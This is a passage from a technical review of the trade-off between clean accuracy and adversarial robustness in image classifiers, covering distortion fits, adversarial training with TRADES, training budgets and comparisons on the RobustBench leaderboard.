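4. Repeat this binary search to close in on the smallest ε that works.

The attack reached its target almost every time. A single large step did so in fewer than 3% of cases.

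Plotting the average distortion against accuracy, Su and colleagues fitted this line:

ℓ∞ distortion = [2.9 × ln(clean error) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

AlexNet, the oldest network in the study, has a clean error of 43.1%. The natural logarithm of 0.431 is −0.84, so the formula gives a distortion of (−2.44 + 6.2) × 10⁻², or about 0.038. NASNet has a clean error of 17.3%, and the same calculation gives about 0.011. Halving the clean error in the formula always lowers the distortion by 2.9 × ln 2 × 10⁻², or about 0.02, which is more than half of AlexNet's value. The table applies the formula to the six networks used to fit the line.

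| Network | Clean accuracy | Distortion on the line | In units of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 0.038 | 9.6 |
| VGG 19 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 6.6 |
| VGG 16 | 71.5% | 0.026 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 77.8% | 0.018 | 4.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 0.011 | 2.8 |

The last column assumes that colour values run from 0 to 1. Su and colleagues give that range in the formulas for two of their other attacks but not for this one, and the range varies across ImageNet software. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, point out that the TensorFlow version of MobileNet rescales colour values to run from −1 to 1, so a change of 1 covers only half of the full range. If the distortions were on that scale, the values in the last column would be half as large. NASNet falls below RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 on either scale.

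Even on the 0 to 1 scale, AlexNet's 9.6/255 does not mean that it withstands a budget of 4/255. The figure is the average change needed to reach one randomly chosen wrong class. RobustBench's test counts any wrong answer, and an attacker can usually find one with a smaller change.

Su and colleagues suggest that accurate networks are more fragile because they are more sensitive. A network that learns to separate similar breeds of dog makes fewer errors, but a smaller change to an image may be enough to make it mistake one breed for another.

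### Why the line is not a general law

Su and colleagues fitted the line to only six of the 18 networks, which they chose because they lie on the Pareto frontier. A network is on the frontier if no other network in the study is both more accurate and more robust. Any such frontier slopes downwards, even if accuracy and robustness are unrelated, because it excludes every network that is worse than another on both measures. The slope alone is therefore not evidence that higher accuracy reduces robustness.

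The number of networks on the frontier is slightly better evidence. If accuracy and robustness were unrelated, about 3.5 of 18 networks would be on the frontier on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/18), but here six are. However, the two VGG networks are closely related, so the six are not independent.

The networks off the frontier fit the claim less well. One MobileNet has 59.1% clean accuracy, close to AlexNet's, yet Su and colleagues count it among the most vulnerable. They found that a network's family mattered more for robustness than its size. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were slightly more robust to per-pixel changes and tended to be more accurate. The ResNets, for example, go from 75.6% clean accuracy with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152.

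The line also fails outside the range of the data. It reaches zero when ln(clean error) is −6.2/2.9, which is a clean error of 11.8% and a clean accuracy of 88.2%. Above that accuracy, the formula gives a negative distortion, which is impossible. CoCa, a 2022 model that is the best undefended ImageNet model in Bunzel's 2026 benchmark, has 91.0% clean accuracy, so its distortion under the formula would be −0.008. Among the study's other measures, the line for a strong ℓ2 attack reaches zero at 85.2% clean accuracy, and the line for CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on the minimum distortion without attacking the network, reaches zero at 93.4%.

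The choice of images could also have tilted the comparison. AlexNet faced only the images that it could classify, which were probably the easier ones, while NASNet faced many harder ones as well. Su and colleagues checked for this by repeating the attacks on 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly. The trend remained, and the fitted ℓ∞ line became steeper, with 4.3 in place of 2.9 and 8.5 in place of 6.2. (They print exactly the same line for a different test, in which the target was the least likely class, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

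Image size is harder to rule out. The networks take pictures of different sizes, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later found that attacks need smaller changes at higher resolutions. The study's ℓ2 measure may also make networks that take large pictures look more fragile than they are, because Su and colleagues divided each distortion by the number of pixels. If an attacker changes every pixel by the same amount, a picture with four times as many pixels has twice the ℓ2 distortion, but half as much after the division.

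### Tests on other collections of models

An earlier, smaller comparison by Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, suggested the opposite. They attacked eight ImageNet networks on 10,000 training images that all eight classified correctly, and the more accurate networks generally took larger changes to fool. In one photograph of a tiger shark, the largest change to any colour value was 1/255 for VGG-16 and 9/255 for ResNet-152. However, the attacks moved each image in a single direction until the network's answer changed. This can overstate the smallest change needed, and by more for some networks than for others, so the result is weaker evidence than that of Su and colleagues.

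The largest modern test also found that more accurate models tend to be more robust. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet models, nearly all undefended. They attacked each model with the one-step method and with ten steps of projected gradient descent, both at 8/255. They divided the accuracy under each attack by the clean accuracy, so that models would not score well merely because their clean accuracy was higher, and combined the two results into one score. The rank correlation between this score and clean accuracy was +0.44, on a scale where +1 means the more accurate model is always the more robust one and 0 means no relation.

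The few adversarially trained models in the collection cannot explain this result. They were less accurate and much more robust than their undefended counterparts, so they lower the correlation.

The weakness of the attacks is a bigger concern. Some of the undefended models were trained with a recipe called A1, which combines 600 passes through the data with a different loss function and other refinements. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 0.55, compared with 0.03 for the standard version and 0.36 for an adversarially trained one. Hesse and colleagues think the A1 recipe moves the decision boundary further from the images. But when they switched to AutoAttack, the A1 models' average score fell from 0.47 to 0.05, which suggests the recipe mostly made the simpler attacks fail.

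Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of similar models that differed mainly in how they were trained. These comparisons are more informative than the overall correlation because they partly separate accuracy from network design. All five changes in the table raised average clean accuracy.

| Change in training | Clean accuracy | Score under simple attacks | Score under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
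| Larger dataset, convolutional networks | 82% → 84% | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| Larger dataset, transformers | 81% → 84% | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| First learning from images without labels | 81% → 84% | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Mixing labelled and unlabelled images | 80% → 82% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| A1 recipe | 79% → 80% | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |

Only the transformers, a newer type of network, lost robustness as they gained accuracy. In the other four comparisons, the AutoAttack score stayed the same or rose by one or two hundredths. Hesse and colleagues report that the statistically significant correlations across the whole collection, including the one between accuracy and robustness, also held under AutoAttack.

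### How little robustness there is to lose

Under AutoAttack, nearly all the undefended models in this collection kept less than 10% of their clean accuracy. The average, leaving out the top and bottom tenths, was 4%. At that rate, a model with 80% clean accuracy would have a robust accuracy of about 3%, close to the 0% of the leaderboard's undefended CIFAR-10 model. The budget was probably RobustBench's 4/255, because the adversarially trained models kept about 68% of their clean accuracy, similar to the 64% implied by the ImageNet averages that Bunzel reports for robust models at 4/255.

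The study by Hesse and colleagues does not directly repeat the 2018 study because they did not measure minimum distortion, which would better distinguish between such fragile models.

Undefended models can also differ in robustness when the budget is smaller. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results at a budget of 0.25 for four undefended networks trained on ImageNet100, a smaller version of ImageNet. This is almost certainly an ℓ2 limit, since 0.25 would be an unusually large per-pixel budget, about 64/255.

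| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 83.30% | 57.48% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 82.52% | 41.36% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.50% | 51.44% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.00% | 45.92% |

The most accurate network was also the most robust, but the second most accurate was the least robust. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, though the spread in robustness fits the earlier finding that a network's family matters.

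Comparing one network at different stages of training also keeps the design fixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, did this with three undefended networks on CIFAR-10, attacking them with projected gradient descent. Between the first and the fiftieth pass through the training data, a GoogLeNet's clean accuracy rose from 67.71% to 86.61%, while its robust accuracy fell from 10.64% to 0.08%. The other two also ended with higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, although one, a ResNet, briefly improved on both.

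This is the clearest evidence since 2018 for a trade-off among undefended models, and Zhang and colleagues regard it as an intrinsic property of neural networks. Their results on handwritten digits do not fit that view, because two of the three networks improved on both measures. One network's clean accuracy rose from 97.31% to 98.72%, and its robust accuracy rose from 41.44% to 53.74%. Gradient masking may account for some of the gain in robust accuracy, because networks often become more confident as training continues, but it cannot explain the fall on CIFAR-10.

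More accurate undefended models seem to do better against attackers who cannot see inside them. Awad and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures to fool four small undefended networks, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on eight larger ones. Averaged over the four source networks, accuracy fell from 84.35% to 51.5% for EfficientNetV2-L, the most accurate of the eight, and from 73.05% to 17.9% for MobileNetV3-Large. NASNet-Large kept 35.0% accuracy, while the less accurate DenseNet-201 kept only 21.2%. Part of the difference comes from similar architecture, since DenseNet-201 did worst on pictures prepared on a smaller DenseNet.

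Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar advantage for larger models under a looser definition of an attack. They tested 36 modern models on pictures with patterned masks, added objects, blur and other visible alterations, with no limit on the size of the change. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a drop of about 3 points. The attacks did not use the models' gradients, so these gains are little evidence of resistance to an attacker who can calculate the worst change within a per-pixel budget.

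## How does adversarial training exchange clean accuracy for robustness?

Undefended models have almost no robustness at the usual budgets, however accurate they are, so developers who want robustness must train for it. The standard method is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images that an attack has altered. This usually lowers clean accuracy, and developers can roughly control the size of the drop by adjusting the weight on robustness in the training loss and the budget of the attack used in training.

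### Training against an attacker

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and δ for a change within the budget. The attacker picks the change that raises the loss most, and the developer looks for the weights that minimise the average of these worst losses. Ordinary training minimises the average loss with δ fixed at zero. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this formula.

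In practice, each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of training images, often 128 of them.
2. Hold the network's weights fixed and attack each image, usually with ten steps of projected gradient descent.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

The next batch meets a slightly different network, so the attack has to start afresh every time.

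The fourth part needs justification because changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth and δ is the worst change, a small step against the gradient computed with δ held fixed also lowers the maximum loss. Neither condition holds exactly, because functions such as ReLU have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. But in their experiments, the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

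In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under the twenty-step attack. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, which is 7.9 percentage points lower than the 95.2% achieved with ordinary training.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues count it in forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the network from image to scores. An ordinary training step costs about three: one to get the scores and the equivalent of two to compute the gradient for the weights. With a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss, described below, a step costs about 27:

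| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with one forward pass and a gradient for the image | 20 |
| Predictions on the unaltered images, which the attack needs | 1 |
| Predictions on unaltered and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Gradient for the weights, on twice as many images | 4 |

That is nine times the computation of ordinary training. By the same count, the seven-step method of Mądry and colleagues takes about 17 forward passes, or just under six times as much as ordinary training.

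A one-step attack would need only about five, but training with it can fail completely. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way learned to withstand the one-step attack but no stronger ones. *Make Some Noise* (2022) reports a sudden failure of this kind. A network trained with a one-step method had 46.08% accuracy under a 50-step attack at 8/255 when the training budget was also 8/255, but 0% when the training budget was 12/255.

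### What the training moves

Suppose every picture is a single grey value between 0 and 1. The training set has ten cats at 0.40, nine dogs at 0.70 and one unusual dog at 0.45. The classifier uses a threshold, labelling pictures below it as cats and pictures above it as dogs.

Ordinary training can put the threshold at 0.425, which classifies all twenty pictures correctly. But with a budget of 0.1, an attacker can push every cat and the unusual dog across the threshold. Only the other nine dogs are safe, so robust accuracy is 45%. Adversarial training would favour a threshold of about 0.55. An attacker can then raise the cats only to 0.50 and lower the nine dogs only to 0.60, so all nineteen are safe, but the unusual dog is misclassified even without an attack. Clean accuracy falls from 100% to 95%, and robust accuracy rises from 45% to 95%.

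In this example, training has to give up classifying one picture correctly, because no threshold can protect both the unusual dog and the cats. Mądry and colleagues illustrate a different case with points on a plane. A per-pixel budget lets each point move anywhere within a square around it. A straight line separates the points but cuts through some of the squares, while a more complicated boundary separates all the squares. That boundary classifies every training image correctly, but it may fit new images less well and takes a larger network to represent. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against projected gradient descent, some gave every image the same class, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training.

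Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Alignment* that the loss of clean accuracy is commonly explained by the complicated boundary. They also tested which training images are responsible. They picked out CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack of only 0.8/255, and during training they attacked these images weakly or not at all. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved with the weak attack. When they spared the other images instead, the network lost much of its robustness. Full-strength attacks on the images nearest the boundary therefore seem to lower clean accuracy and add almost no robustness, at least for the one fairly small network tested.

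### The weight on robustness

The formula of Mądry and colleagues has no setting for how much clean accuracy matters. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2019 paper divides robust error into clean error and boundary error, proposed a loss called TRADES with one term for each:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β × max L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x, where f(x) stands for the network's predictions. The second term penalizes how far an attacked version x′ can move those predictions. It doesn't use the correct label, so a network can reduce this penalty to zero by giving every image the same prediction. The weight β, written 1/λ in the original paper, sets how much the penalty counts.

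For example, suppose two networks classify the same image, with only two possible classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 90%, which falls to 45% under attack. Network B gives it 75%, which falls to 65%. The ordinary loss is 0.11 for A and 0.29 for B. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is 0.45 for A and 0.02 for B.

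| Weight β | Total loss of A | Total loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 2.37 | 0.40 |

Training selects A with the small weight and B with the large one. A is more confident on the unaltered image but wrong under attack.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of the weight. They used a per-pixel budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with a twenty-step attack.

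| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Every increase in the weight lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, but the gain in robustness per point of clean accuracy lost was much smaller at high weights. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raised robust accuracy by 11.18 points. Going from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.39. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16% across the same range of weights, while robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues think the trade-off is smaller there because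 digits are easier to classify.

The attack in this experiment is weaker than AutoAttack, and the figures for small weights are the most doubtful. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that gradient masking makes some networks trained with this loss look more robust than they are, and that the problem gets worse as the weight gets smaller.

Two newer experiments vary the weight and measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. Both use a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and add a million synthetic images to the training set. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) computes the penalty from squared differences instead of the usual formula. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) keeps the usual formula but uses more realistic synthetic images. The table lists clean accuracy, then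 robust accuracy.

| Weight β | 2022 experiment | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.28% / 60.13% | 92.46% / 62.32% |
| 3 | 88.60% / 60.89% | 91.83% / 63.03% |
| 4 | 87.89% / 61.11% | 91.30% / 63.11% |
| 5 | 87.19% / 61.05% | 91.12% / 63.35% |
| 6 | 86.64% / 60.78% | 90.77% / 63.23% |
| 7 | – | 90.39% / 63.29% |
| 8 | – | 90.25% / 63.19% |

Clean accuracy still falls steadily as the weight rises, but robust accuracy barely changes. In the 2022 experiment, lowering the weight from 6 to 2 raises clean accuracy by 2.64 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.65 points. The 2023 paper provides only weak evidence for its conclusion that large weights reduce robustness. Its robust accuracy figures for weights of 5 to 8 lie within 0.16 points of one another, and five training runs at a single setting varied with a standard deviation of 0.12. It is safer to conclude that, in these two setups,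 raising the weight much above 3 or 4 lowers clean accuracy and adds almost no robustness. Neither experiment tests a weight below 2, where the 2019 results changed most.

### The budget used in training

A network trained with a larger budget must resist larger changes. In the cat and dog example, a budget of 0.2 could raise the cats to 0.60 and lower the nine dogs to 0.50, so no threshold could protect more than ten of the twenty pictures.

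*SORA* (2026) compares several low-compute training methods on CIFAR-10 at four budgets. The table shows two that did not collapse, N-FGSM and SORA itself. The paper measures robust accuracy with a ten-step attack. The attack's budget evidently grows with the training budget, since robust accuracy falls so steeply.

| Training budget | N-FGSM, clean / robust | SORA, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
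| 4/255 | 87.40% / 66.44% | 87.85% / 66.86% |
| 8/255 | 79.05% / 48.73% | 79.90% / 48.64% |
| 12/255 | 69.36% / 37.54% | 72.18% / 37.32% |
| 16/255 | 61.20% / 29.23% | 67.66% / 27.12% |

Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 26 points for N-FGSM and 20 points for SORA. Methods that need more compute also show a large drop. *MemLoss* (2025) reports 73.35% clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES at 12/255, close to both figures in the table.

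These robust accuracies aren't directly comparable across rows, because the attack changes along with the training. To measure the effect of a larger training budget, we need to hold the attack fixed. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, using a twenty-step attack on ResNet-18 networks with CIFAR-10.

| Attack budget | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
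|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.85% | 79.08% | 76.69% | 71.01% |
| 4/255 | 56.39% | 65.46% | 68.50% | 65.20% |
| 8/255 | 19.37% | 36.20% | 48.77% | 52.53% |
| 12/255 | 4.28% | 15.48% | 31.17% | 39.27% |

Against attacks of 2, 4 and 8/255, the best network in the table was trained at a larger budget than the attack. Sridhar and colleagues therefore recommend training slightly above the budget that a classifier has to withstand. But training far above it can reduce accuracy under attack. Against an attack of 2/255, the network trained at 12/255 is 8 points less accurate than the one trained at 4/255, because training at a large budget lowers clean accuracy, which limits accuracy under a weak attack.

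Sridhar and colleagues describe the clean accuracies of all their networks as similar, around 85%, but their results make this doubtful for the network trained with the largest budget, 12/255. Its accuracy rises from 58.97% to 65.20% to 71.01% as the attack shrinks from 6/255 to 4/255 to 2/255. If that trend continues to zero attack, its clean accuracy is about 76%.

*Make Some Noise* reports the loss of clean accuracy for another one-step method, GradAlign. With the attack fixed at 8/255, training with a larger budget raised robust accuracy from 48.14% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.9% to 73.29%. Losing 8.6 points of clean accuracy to gain 2.5 points of robust accuracy is a poor trade-off for most purposes, and the paper concludes that the one-step methods it compares work best when the training and test budgets are equal.

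### Changing a setting and changing the recipe

These experiments all vary one setting and keep the rest of the training recipe fixed, including the network design, data, loss function and length of training. Over much of that setting's range, clean accuracy falls as robust accuracy rises. Models trained with different recipes may not follow this pattern, because a better recipe can raise both.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of each. The four models below use the same network design, and their robust accuracies come from a twenty-step attack on CIFAR-10.

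| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.29% | – |
| Method of Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Replacing the older method with TRADES at a weight of 1 improves both clean and robust accuracy. Increasing the weight from 1 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 3.72 points and raises robust accuracy by 7.47 points. The drop in clean accuracy from the second row to the fourth therefore comes entirely from the higher weight.

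Changing the training recipe can affect accuracy much more than changing any setting. With a weight of 5, the 2019 ResNet-18 had 81.72% clean and 50.64% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same weight for the leading CIFAR-10 model, which has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, the latter under the harder AutoAttack. Both accuracies are higher because the improved recipe uses a larger network and many more images.

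A poor training recipe can also lower both clean accuracy and robustness. In the 2023 paper, a network trained without synthetic images performed best after 86 of 400 passes through the data, with 84.41% clean accuracy and 54.57% accuracy under AutoAttack. By the end of training, these had fallen to 82.18% and 44.89%.

The trade-off can exist even if the more accurate models on a leaderboard are also the more robust ones. The developers of each model may still have had to choose between accuracy and robustness when they set the weight and the budget.

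The same distinction matters when judging a new defence. Gonçalves and colleagues compare several components that developers can add to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Without any of them, the network has 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. One component, FPCM, is a clear improvement because it raises both, to 85.51% and 46.14%. Another, EMFF, raises robust accuracy to 45.84% but lowers clean accuracy to 81.82%, a gain of 1.56 points for a loss of 3.22. In the 2019 experiment, raising the TRADES weight from 2 to 5 added 2.42 points of robust accuracy and lost 3.50 points of clean accuracy, with no new component. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different attacks and losses, but the EMFF figures alone are no reason to think that EMFF beats changing the weight.

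Testing a new method at several settings gives a fairer comparison. *MemLoss*, which reuses adversarial examples from earlier in training, varies the TRADES weight with and without the reused examples and plots both curves. At similar clean accuracy, the networks trained with the reused examples are consistently more robust.

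## How much accuracy do published robust models give up?

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has clean accuracy 1 to 6 percentage points lower than undefended models, depending on which one we compare it with. Most gaps are larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2018

The oldest method on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is from Mądry and colleagues, whose 2018 entry has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The leading entry, from 2024, has 93.68% and 73.71%. Clean error and robust error have therefore both fallen by slightly more than half. The table lists the best entry from each year in which the best-known robust accuracy rose.

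| Year | Clean accuracy | Best-known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy rose with every record, which is compatible with a trade-off because each record came from a new recipe.

Clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to an entry's robustness. Four entries have clean accuracies between 93.68% and 93.79%, but their best-known robust accuracies are 73.71%, 63.89%, 64.20% and 0.26%.

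The two newest records may overstate the progress. The 2023 model trained on 50 million synthetic images and the 2024 model on 300 million. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that large synthetic collections resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do, and that models gained most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test set gave about as much robustness as training on all of them. Pan and colleagues argue that generating enough images will produce near-copies of some test images by chance, so the scores may not carry over to new photographs. The 1% experiment is good evidence that the similar images produce much of the robustness, but it doesn't show how far the leading scores would fall on a fresh test set.

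### The leaders on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Clean and robust accuracy also rose on the other two datasets. The table lists clean accuracy, then best-known robust accuracy, for the most robust entry of 2019 and the current leader.

| Dataset and budget | Best of 2019 | Current leader |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 89.69% / 59.53% | 93.68% / 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 59.23% / 28.42% | 75.22% / 42.66% |
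| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.56% / 29.22% | 78.62% / 59.68% |

MeanSparse models would lead on all three datasets if AutoAttack were the only test, but stronger attacks have lowered their scores. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists one such model at 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.25% after correcting for stronger attacks.

MIMIR Swin-L, a transformer, leads the ImageNet table that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. Its robust accuracy is 0.12 points higher than the runner-up's, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 tested. The runner-up has slightly higher clean accuracy, at 78.92%, so the two models are effectively tied.

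The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024 and lacks at least one stronger ImageNet model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. Their method, AdvXL, limits computation by training mostly on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on larger images with stronger ones. On the leaderboard's test, they measured a robust accuracy of 71.0%, more than 11 points above MIMIR's. They report a clean accuracy of 83.9%, about 5 points above MIMIR's.

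### Comparing 186 models with undefended ones

A leaderboard of robust models ranks them against one another, so it can't show what they give up. In July 2026 Bunzel published a benchmark, VanillaBench, that calculates this for 186 RobustBench entries:

accuracy gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of an undefended model

A gap of −5 means that the robust model classifies five fewer of every 100 unaltered images correctly. Bunzel calculates it against several undefended references:

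- the best result on Papers with Code, a website that collects published results
- the median result on the same site, and the median of its ten best
- the best result up to the year in which the robust model appeared
- an undefended network of the same design, or of a similar design if nobody has published a figure for the exact one.

The table gives the mean gap in percentage points for each of RobustBench's four settings.

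| Setting | Models | Best | Best by same year | Median of top ten | Median | Matched design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.9 | −11.8 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.7 | −7.5 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −29.4 | −27.2 | −24.3 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −17.8 | −16.7 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

Matching by year changes little because undefended models reached their highest listed accuracy early, in 2020 on CIFAR-10 and in 2022 on ImageNet. Using the median matters much more on ImageNet, where 105 undefended results range from 38.1% to 91.0%. The site lists only 20 to 22 results for each of the two CIFAR datasets, most of them very high, so the CIFAR-10 median of 98.90% is not the accuracy of a typical classifier.

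The two CIFAR-10 rows use the same images and classes but different limits on the attacker. The mean accuracy gap to a matched design is less than half as large under the weaker ℓ2 limit, although the two groups of models also differ.

These averages combine methods from 2018 with methods from 2024. For someone choosing a model now, the ten most robust entries in each setting are more informative. Bunzel finds that they trail the best undefended model by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. Bunzel ranks them by AutoAttack's figures, but ranking by best-known robust accuracy would change the CIFAR-10 gap only from 5.9 to 6.0 points.

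### The baseline decides the answer

The leading CIFAR-10 model's gap is five times larger against the best undefended model than against the one on the leaderboard.

| Undefended reference for CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Gap of the leading robust model |
|---|---|---|
| The leaderboard's WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | −1.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, figure used by Bunzel | 96.00% | −2.3 |
| Median on Papers with Code | 98.90% | −5.2 |
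| Best on Papers with Code | 99.50% | −5.8 |

The first two rows use the same network design, but their accuracies differ by 1.2 points. A design has no single undefended accuracy because the result also depends on the training recipe. The leading robust model uses a much larger design, WideResNet-94-16, for which Bunzel found no published undefended accuracy.

On ImageNet, whether a robust model appears to gain or lose accuracy can depend on the baseline. MIMIR Swin-L is 2.1 points more accurate than the leaderboard's undefended model, a ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy, but 12.4 points less accurate than CoCa, the best undefended model. It appears to gain accuracy over the ResNet-50 because it is a larger, newer network. The most robust ResNet-50 in the list from Croce and colleagues has 64.02% clean accuracy, 12.5 points below the undefended version.

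RobustBench provides undefended baselines for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although Bunzel writes that it provides none. These baselines are weak enough that the leading robust models appear to give up almost no accuracy, or even to gain some.

The right baseline for measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself is the same network trained on the same images without attacks. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) comes close to this comparison on ImageNet with three sizes of XCiT, a type of transformer.

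| Network | Undefended clean accuracy | Robust version's clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 80.36% | 72.34% | −8.0 |
| XCiT-M12 | 81.71% | 74.04% | −7.7 |
| XCiT-L12 | 82.65% | 73.76% | −8.9 |

The paper reports a drop in accuracy of about 10%. That is correct as a share of the original accuracy, but the drop is closer to 8 percentage points. The largest network has the largest drop, possibly because it needed a stronger attack during training than the other two.

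Someone choosing a classifier to use needs a different comparison, with the most accurate undefended model they could run instead. It doesn't matter here if the undefended model has a better design or learned from more images. Someone who could run CoCa gives up 12.4 points of accuracy by choosing MIMIR. With the AdvXL model, the loss would be only 7.1 points, less than for any model in Bunzel's benchmark. AdvXL would also beat the median undefended ImageNet result by 1.3 points, which none of the benchmark's robust models does.

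Comparing a robust model with an undefended one of the same design can also understate the loss of accuracy. Bunzel takes many of the undefended accuracies from the original architecture papers, while the newest robust models benefit from later training methods and far more images. RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data, so it lists the leading CIFAR-10 model as using no extra data. An undefended network trained on the same images might be more accurate than the published figure.

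### Errors in the benchmark

The most serious error in the benchmark affects CIFAR-100, where Bunzel seems to have calculated two models' accuracy gaps from a CIFAR-10 reference. Of the 184 models for which Bunzel found a matched design, 94 have only a proxy, meaning a similar network whose undefended accuracy is known. The proxy for WideResNet-70-16 is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two CIFAR-100 models have clean accuracies of 75.13% and 60.86%, with gaps of −20.21 and −34.48 points respectively, so both imply a reference accuracy of exactly 95.34%. The CIFAR-100 reference for WideResNet-28-10 is only 80.75%.

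The CIFAR-100 leaderboard has six single networks of this design. If all six have the wrong reference, replacing it with 80.75% shrinks the mean gap from 17.5 to about 15.2 points. Bunzel reports a gap of 14.0 points for exact matches alone, but that covers only ten of the 38 models. Either figure is more believable than 17.5. On CIFAR-10, using only exact matches slightly widens the gap, from 7.6 to 7.9 points under the ℓ∞ budget and from 3.5 to 4.0 under the ℓ2 budget.

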